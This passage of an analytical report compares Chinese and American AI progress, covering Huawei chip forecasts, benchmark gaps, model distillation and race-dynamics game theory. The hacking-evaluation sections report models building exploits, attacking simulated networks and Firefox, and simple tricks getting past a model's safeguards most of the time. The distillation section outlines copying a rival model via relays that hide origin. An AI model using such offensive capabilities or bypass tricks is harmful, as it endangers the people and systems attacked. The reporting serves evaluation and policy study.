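| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
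| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's expected output is 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is 3.8%. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. About 43% of the computing power in Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and another 43% comes from a chip that is poorly suited to training.

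The Chinese HBM is the most doubtful part. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its HBM came from. If none of the 240,000 chips appeared, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

### How much memory can China make?

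Forecasts of China's HBM output for 2026 differed more than threefold. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. In February 2026, AI Frontiers forecast about seven million from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, but called its estimate highly uncertain. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would use only about one million stacks, at four per chip.

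Much of the difference comes from timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

The higher forecast would have given China many more chips while barely reducing Nvidia's lead. If Huawei had received three-quarters of the forecast seven million memory stacks and lost a fifth in packaging, it could have made about a million 950DTs. Its total output would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly 50% more than under the lower forecast but still less than 6% of Nvidia's.

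News from late 2026 fits the lower forecasts better. CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E, a newer type of memory, but only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Huawei has also admitted that it can't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

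### Forecasts to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI's main forecast counts only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM, because the foreign stockpile should run out in 2026.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output from Chinese HBM, H100-equivalents | 0.12 million | about 1 million | 12 to 18 million |
| Nvidia's output, H100-equivalents | 23 million | nearly 100 million | no forecast |
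| Huawei as a share of Nvidia | 0.5% | 1% | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The 2030 case assumes that China's capacity to make HBM grows 18-fold in four years. Epoch AI calls the calculation rough because Huawei has not published specifications for its 2030 chips.

More memory will help Huawei most in the next two years, and better lithography will matter more after that. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia almost 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink to 11-fold in memory but grow to ninefold in computing power per gigabyte, for a total lead of about 100-fold.

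Several developments could prove the forecast too low:

- **CXMT's yields.** If CXMT matched SK Hynix, it would get two to three times as much HBM from the same wafers, though Epoch AI already assumes some improvement. CXMT can afford to expand, because a worldwide memory shortage has raised its profits, according to Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*.
- **Smuggled memory.** Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM would lift Huawei's 2028 output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.
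- **Slower memory.** Huawei plans a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If it avoids HBM as the 950PR does, Huawei could make many more chips than the forecast shows, mostly for inference.
- **A Chinese EUV machine before 2030.** It would let SMIC print denser chips with fewer passes, but SMIC would still need time to install enough machines and learn to use them.

Making more chips is unlikely to be enough unless the chips also get better. McGuire calculated in 2025 that matching Nvidia in 2027 would take about 200 million Huawei chips. By that calculation, even with generous assumptions about yield, a chipmaker that devoted half its output to these chips would need to produce 11 million wafers a year. Patel and colleagues' forecast for SMIC's advanced lines in 2027 comes to less than a million wafers.

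### The case that China is close behind

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. McGuire argued that Nvidia had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted permission to sell to China. If Washington allowed sales only of chips slightly better than China's best, he argued, American companies could sell more advanced chips when China's seemed better. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants to keep the controls, so he has a stake in concluding that China is further behind.

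McGuire probably underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. His "very aggressive" scenario from December 2025 assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. Even in that scenario, Huawei's computing power would be only about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Huawei aims to replace Nvidia in China and compete with it abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chinese commentators tend to emphasise running models cheaply. Analysts told the state-run Global Times that domestic chips could already handle many inference tasks and were catching up with Nvidia's H200, as Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The 950DT's memory speed of 4 terabytes per second, against the H200's 4.8, supports their view. One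 analyst also called the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck and said that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

The article also cites SMIC's total capacity of 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but this is a poor measure of how many AI chips it can make. That total equals about 500,000 of the larger wafers used for advanced chips, and only about an eighth of it is on SMIC's advanced lines.

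China already makes enough AI chips for some purposes that worry Washington. The 910Cs and 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are together rated as equal to about 500,000 H100s. About 100,000 H100-class chips could complete a modern frontier training run in five weeks, so even if Huawei's chips fell a quarter short of their ratings, one year's output could support several such runs at once. A developer would still have to gather enough of the chips in one place and get Huawei's software to work at that scale, which DeepSeek could not do with R2.

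## How far behind are models built with fewer chips, and why is the gap not larger?

In 2026, most independent tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The delay formula predicts a gap of 7 to 11 months from China's shortage of computing power alone, so Chinese developers are slightly closer than it predicts. American companies and officials attribute much of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. There is good evidence that Chinese companies do this, but it is much harder to tell how many months it saves them.

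### How test scores become months

Testers usually measure the gap as the time since the leader's models reached the level of the follower's newest one. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI therefore put the gap at eight months.

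To decide that two models are equally capable, the tester has to combine the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method of marking exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With one more unit of ability it succeeds 73% of the time, and with one unit less, 27%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

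CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time, compared with 88% on an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time. The two models therefore look much more alike on easy tests.

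For the same reason, a percentage gap is a poor measure of how many months behind a model is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. If V4 Pro matches GPT-5, the best American models gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. At that rate, models scoring 98% and 95% on the same test would be about three months apart, while models scoring 50% and 47% would be only about 11 days apart.

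CAISI's method is backward-looking, but a government may care more about how long its rival will take to match today's best model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, was well ahead of K3, and scaling01 expected Chinese models to take about 11 months to match it.

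The time a rival will take to match today's leading models is a forecast until it catches up. In one completed case, DeepSeek R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *How far behind are open models?* Such comparisons may slightly favour American companies, because the first model to pass a threshold has often been helped by luck, and testers tend to run more closed models than open ones.

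Comparing release dates understates the leader's advantage. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. In scaling01's view, American companies were also holding back stronger models in July, which made K3 look closer than it was.

### Why held-out tests show a larger gap

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind, roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI's estimate differs partly because it included two held-out tests, whose questions are not public. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. The last column divides the odds implied by Opus 4.6's score by those implied by V4 Pro's, which helps in comparing the gaps on easy and hard tests.

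| Benchmark | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% | 0.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 46% | 32% | 1.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 60% | 44% | 1.9 |
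| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 63% | 46% | 2.0 |

Test questions and answers published online can end up in training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. Developers also train models on the kinds of tasks in well-known tests and choose which results to publish.

Secrecy probably doesn't fully explain V4 Pro's low scores. The model did nearly as badly on the hacking test, which is public, as on the held-out tests, though CAISI estimated the hacking score from only part of the test. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of the three benchmarks where V4 Pro did worst. These benchmarks also involve unfamiliar puzzles or long tasks, at which V4 Pro may be weaker.

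Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said its GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model passed 42% of PortBench's hidden checks, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.

Kimi K3 drew more attention. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied mainly on rankings by the evaluator Arena, where K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found K3 only about 1.5 months behind. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can train models for directly. The estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses item response theory. Epoch AI also finds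 that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

Moonshot itself published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on 12, but none of the 35 tested hacking.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. A test that once separated the leading models becomes easy for every new model, so the gap seems to close.

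### How far behind they are at hacking

Hacking ability matters most for adversaries. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026. It had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models from the first nine months of 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them.

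Kimi K3 came out that same month, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

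K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten tries, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 could therefore attack a small, poorly defended network on its own, but not reliably.

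*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security company Irregular, also describes a model that was improving but unreliable. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which closed models had begun to solve in early 2026. It solved none of the hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thought K3 was limited more by its unreliability in long operations than by a lack of hacking knowledge.

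Several testers have examined newer Chinese models since August. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out that month, and its developer reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a public hacking benchmark, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Independent results were more mixed:

- Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.
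- Irregular recorded at least one success in 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios, its best result for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model still trailed the leaders.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
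- Epoch AI put it 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The newest test shows the closest match. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's June model. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten tries, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did.

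Ten tries are too few to show which model is better, because a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes. Neither model completed the institute's hardest attack, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both managed.

These results suggest a gap of about four months, counting from the release of Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than April's Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If K3.1 Pro would only have matched Mythos Preview, the gap is closer to six months.

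| Tester | Month in 2026 | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 | General | 4 to 5 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | about 4 |

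Attackers keep getting better tools even if the gap stays the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers spent about $1,000 on computing in October and had GLM-5.3 break into recent versions of Firefox. The model used flaws that Firefox's maker had already fixed in its public code but not yet in users' copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

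### Can a government grade its rivals fairly?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, according to its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. So is BIS, which writes the chip export rules. A large measured gap would suggest that those rules work, but a small one would help officials who want stricter rules, so it isn't obvious which result the department would prefer.

PortBench's tasks are secret, so DeepSeek and other outsiders have to take CAISI's word that they are fair. The hacking tests may also favour American models. American developers let the testers switch off some safeguards to measure their models' full ability, while AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them.

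As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was running properly. It also used Z.ai's instructions when testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Without them, the model's scores were 5% to 10% lower.

The best reason to believe CAISI's estimates is that other testers get similar ones, including Epoch AI, which is independent of the government. Lyptus Research, another private group, found open models 5.7 months behind on hacking (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). CAISI has also reported smaller gaps when it found them. However, most of these testers are American or British, and many use the same public benchmarks.

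### Why fewer chips cost only months

The gap is not larger mainly because the delay formula is logarithmic, so a large difference in compute becomes a small difference in time. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent and smuggle, the formula predicts a delay of about seven months. The measured gap of four to eight months is close to that prediction or slightly smaller.

That prediction ignores the secrecy of the leading American companies about their methods, which could add several months to the gap. Since the measured gap is no larger than predicted, Chinese developers must be learning these methods quickly, inventing their own, or getting the benefits in another way, such as distillation.

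### How distillation works

A company that wants to copy a rival's coding ability, for example, would go through these steps:

1. It writes a large number of prompts that call for that ability, such as programs to repair.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. If the provider blocks users from its country, it can go through a relay that hides where the requests come from.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
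4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. Each correction makes the teacher's answer more likely.
5. It tests the student, finds where it still fails, and writes more prompts of that kind.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the other possible tokens. A hosted model usually returns only the finished text, which carries much less information. The teacher can still help by grading the student's own answers.

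Copying a stronger model's answers can save a lot of compute because good examples take so much of it to produce. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a hard task once in 200 tries needs about 200 attempts to get one success it can learn from, while a stronger model might supply one in a single answer. The copier still needs a capable model of its own to train, and building that model takes most of the compute.

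### What American companies allege

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank that wants to protect America's lead in AI, gives the company's counts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
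| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

Anthropic said the accounts connected with Alibaba were active for about six weeks in spring 2026 and were used mostly for help with reasoning, software engineering and long tasks. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, and Anthropic competes with all four companies.

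OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. When DeepSeek's researchers published their work on R1 in Nature that year, they denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by other companies' AI. Such text is hard to avoid because so much of the web's text now comes from chatbots.

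Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so its outputs could have contributed to the last stages of training but hardly to the long initial run. Moonshot may have used earlier Claude models before then.

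The amounts of text are also small for AI training. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 45 million exchanges would come to about 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek's own exchanges would come to 0.002% of that text. Long coding tasks produce more than 2,000 tokens, and Anthropic presumably missed some accounts. Even so, distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining, though it can teach a model how to reason, use tools or write code.

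The number of exchanges also does not predict which company does best. DeepSeek had the fewest, yet in May its V4 Pro was the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Z.ai is not among the four companies, although its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. Z.ai may have copied other American models, or copied Anthropic's without being caught.

### What distillation leaves out

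A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from the answers that model gives. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at exploiting browser flaws. The American models in that test had their filters off, so they displayed skills that anyone copying their answers could rarely have seen.

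The explanation is plausible, but K3 may instead have had less training in hacking. The weakness was temporary, since K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks three months later. The US government had ordered Anthropic in June to block foreign nationals from using Mythos, so Moonshot probably had few of Mythos's answers to learn from.

Moonshot says it built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It also says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. If so, the version it kept may be closer to the American models than the one it released.

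Distillation also copies single answers better than it copies reliability. A student model trained to imitate finished work encounters few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it gets little practice at recovering from them. Reinforcement learning provides that practice but requires many more chips. This may partly explain why the Chinese models' results are weaker on long network attacks than on short tasks.

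The main limit of distillation is that it needs a stronger model to copy. The copier has to wait until the leader builds that model and lets people use it, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. As the copier's model gets closer to the leader's, further copying adds less. A developer that relied on distillation alone would always stay behind, but one that adds its own training can overtake the leader's model at particular tasks.

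### Talent, published methods and rented chips

Chinese developers would be close behind even without distillation. SCSP's figures, read off a chart of Epoch AI's index, show the gap shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November. Most of the narrowing came more than a year before Anthropic first described distillation campaigns, though not before the period OpenAI's complaint covers. SCSP says Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of copying.

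Talent and published methods explain much of that progress. Researchers who know that something is possible can skip many failed experiments, so catching up takes fewer people and chips than leading does. Under the model of research described earlier, Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind if they had to make every discovery alone. The measured gap is far smaller, so they are clearly using discoveries made elsewhere. They also make discoveries of their own, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods for anyone to use.

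The effect of foreign chips is easier to calculate. Without rented chips, China's usable compute would fall from 3.1 million H100-equivalents to 2.1 million, adding about 1.6 months to the delay if compute triples each year. Losing smuggled chips as well would reduce it to 1.4 million and bring the total added delay to about 3.3 months. Based on these rough figures, access to foreign hardware seems to matter at least as much as distillation plausibly could have.

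Distillation and access to chips also work together, because a company with more chips can train on more of what it copies and then improve on it. Moonshot, which reportedly rents banned Nvidia servers, needed chips for the reinforcement learning that took K3.1 Pro beyond K3. American officials are now trying to restrict both. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, one month more than the gap CAISI measured for V4 Pro.

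## Does competition between countries speed up the development of adversarial capability?

Rivalry between the United States and China has probably sped up the spread of advanced AI to hostile states and groups, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary business competition. The evidence for this effect is strongest in China's drive to make its own chips and in the publication of model weights, which any other adversary can then download. The claim that rivalry makes developers less careful has little direct evidence and rests mainly on mathematical models of technology races, in which export controls can either reduce or increase the danger.

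### State money and chips

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that American restrictions turned China's chip ambitions into an urgent national effort. China was already planning in 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the restrictions. Chan also reports that the Chinese government has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets.

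In the United States, companies spend far more on AI than the armed forces do. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project. Most of the companies' spending would probably happen even without competition from China, because they are competing with each other for customers.

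Palantir and Scale AI both cited competition with China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won defence contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Among companies, however, US spending on AI is now much higher than Chinese spending. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest about $18 billion a year.

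### Imitation

When one country successfully demonstrates a technology, its rivals learn that it is possible and their governments have a reason to fund it. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later.

In January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said that people were calling DeepSeek's R1 model AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how US officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1. The model needed much less compute than people expected, which might have weakened the case for huge data centres. US officials instead argued that efficient Chinese models made building these data centres more urgent.

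Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite both as proof that there is a race. Their study covers what people said, so it cannot show how much of the spending would have happened without such talk.

### Open weights as a way to compete

Chinese companies have less compute and capital than American ones, and many give their models away to attract users. This has worked. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that Alibaba's Qwen is now more popular than Meta's Llama.

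American companies earn more by keeping their best models closed, but the US government increasingly sees this as a weakness. The White House's AI Action Plan treats the shortage of strong American open models as a problem, and Chan suggests that the government pay companies to develop them. Competition for influence therefore gives both countries a reason to publish model weights.

Every release also reaches third parties, such as Russian propagandists and criminal gangs. But companies would release some of these models for commercial reasons even without national rivalry. Well before DeepSeek alarmed US officials, Meta published the Llama model that the Russian propaganda network CopyCop probably uses.

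### Military adoption

American defence officials have cited China as a reason to adopt AI since at least 2019, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Chinese army began using DeepSeek's models within months of their release. Rivalry probably encouraged both, but armies also adopt technology because it is useful, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

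The US and Chinese governments have agreed on some limits. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not limit how widely the armed forces may use AI. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules the same week.

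### Caution before release

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic has also concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of well-funded developers in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. These statements suggest that developers feel unable to slow down alone, but they don't show that any company released a model early because of China.

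Some developers have held back despite the competition. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and Moonshot says it weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Chinese models' safeguards are easier to get past than American ones, according to tests that Chan cites, but the cause could be a lack of money or interest rather than haste.

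### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to examine how much care a developer can take when a rival is close behind. In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works properly equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work properly, it causes a disaster.

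Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can do one of two things:

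- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, so the rival can expect a value of (1 − e) × s.
- **Overtake.** The rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so it can expect a value of about s − Δ.

The rival has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ. Rearranging this gives the most safety that the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1:

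leader's safety = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader took any more care, the rival would gain by taking less care than the leader and winning.

Export controls that hold the rival back widen the leader's lead, which lets the leader be more careful. Some supporters of controls therefore argue that slowing China would let the United States slow down too. But controls can also increase enmity if the rival comes to see the leader's victory as a greater threat.

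| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Controls, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Controls, enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Controls, enmity doubled | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |

Controls that lengthen the lead by half therefore make the race safer only if they raise enmity by less than half. In the last row, the rival takes no precautions. The controls have lowered its capability by 0.1, but abandoning precautions has added 0.2 to its score, so its score is higher than before. If a higher score means finishing sooner, the controls have sped up the rival's development.

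These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, and the model assumes it is equal on both sides. The model also assumes a single prize and treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety work makes an AI system more useful. When everyone's capabilities are known, more teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability.

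### Luck and secrecy

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it with this formula:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead wins. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong's Δ ÷ e. The danger generally rises with decisiveness, because states have little reason to cut corners in a race that depends mostly on luck.

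States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy until the parameter m reached about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. Independent tests that put Chinese models a few months behind American ones could therefore ease competition or intensify it, depending on how much a few months matter.

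Other models cast more doubt on the idea that a longer lead is always safer:

- Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work from 2021 in which a wider gap made the race more dangerous when enmity was high.
- In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals deploy early however large the possible catastrophe, provided that the winner gains a big enough advantage. Waiting protects a state very little if its rival's accident would harm it just as much as its own.

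### What the nuclear race can show

The history of nuclear weapons shows that governments can race against a rival that is making little progress. American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would have one first. Albert Einstein later said that he would not have helped if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

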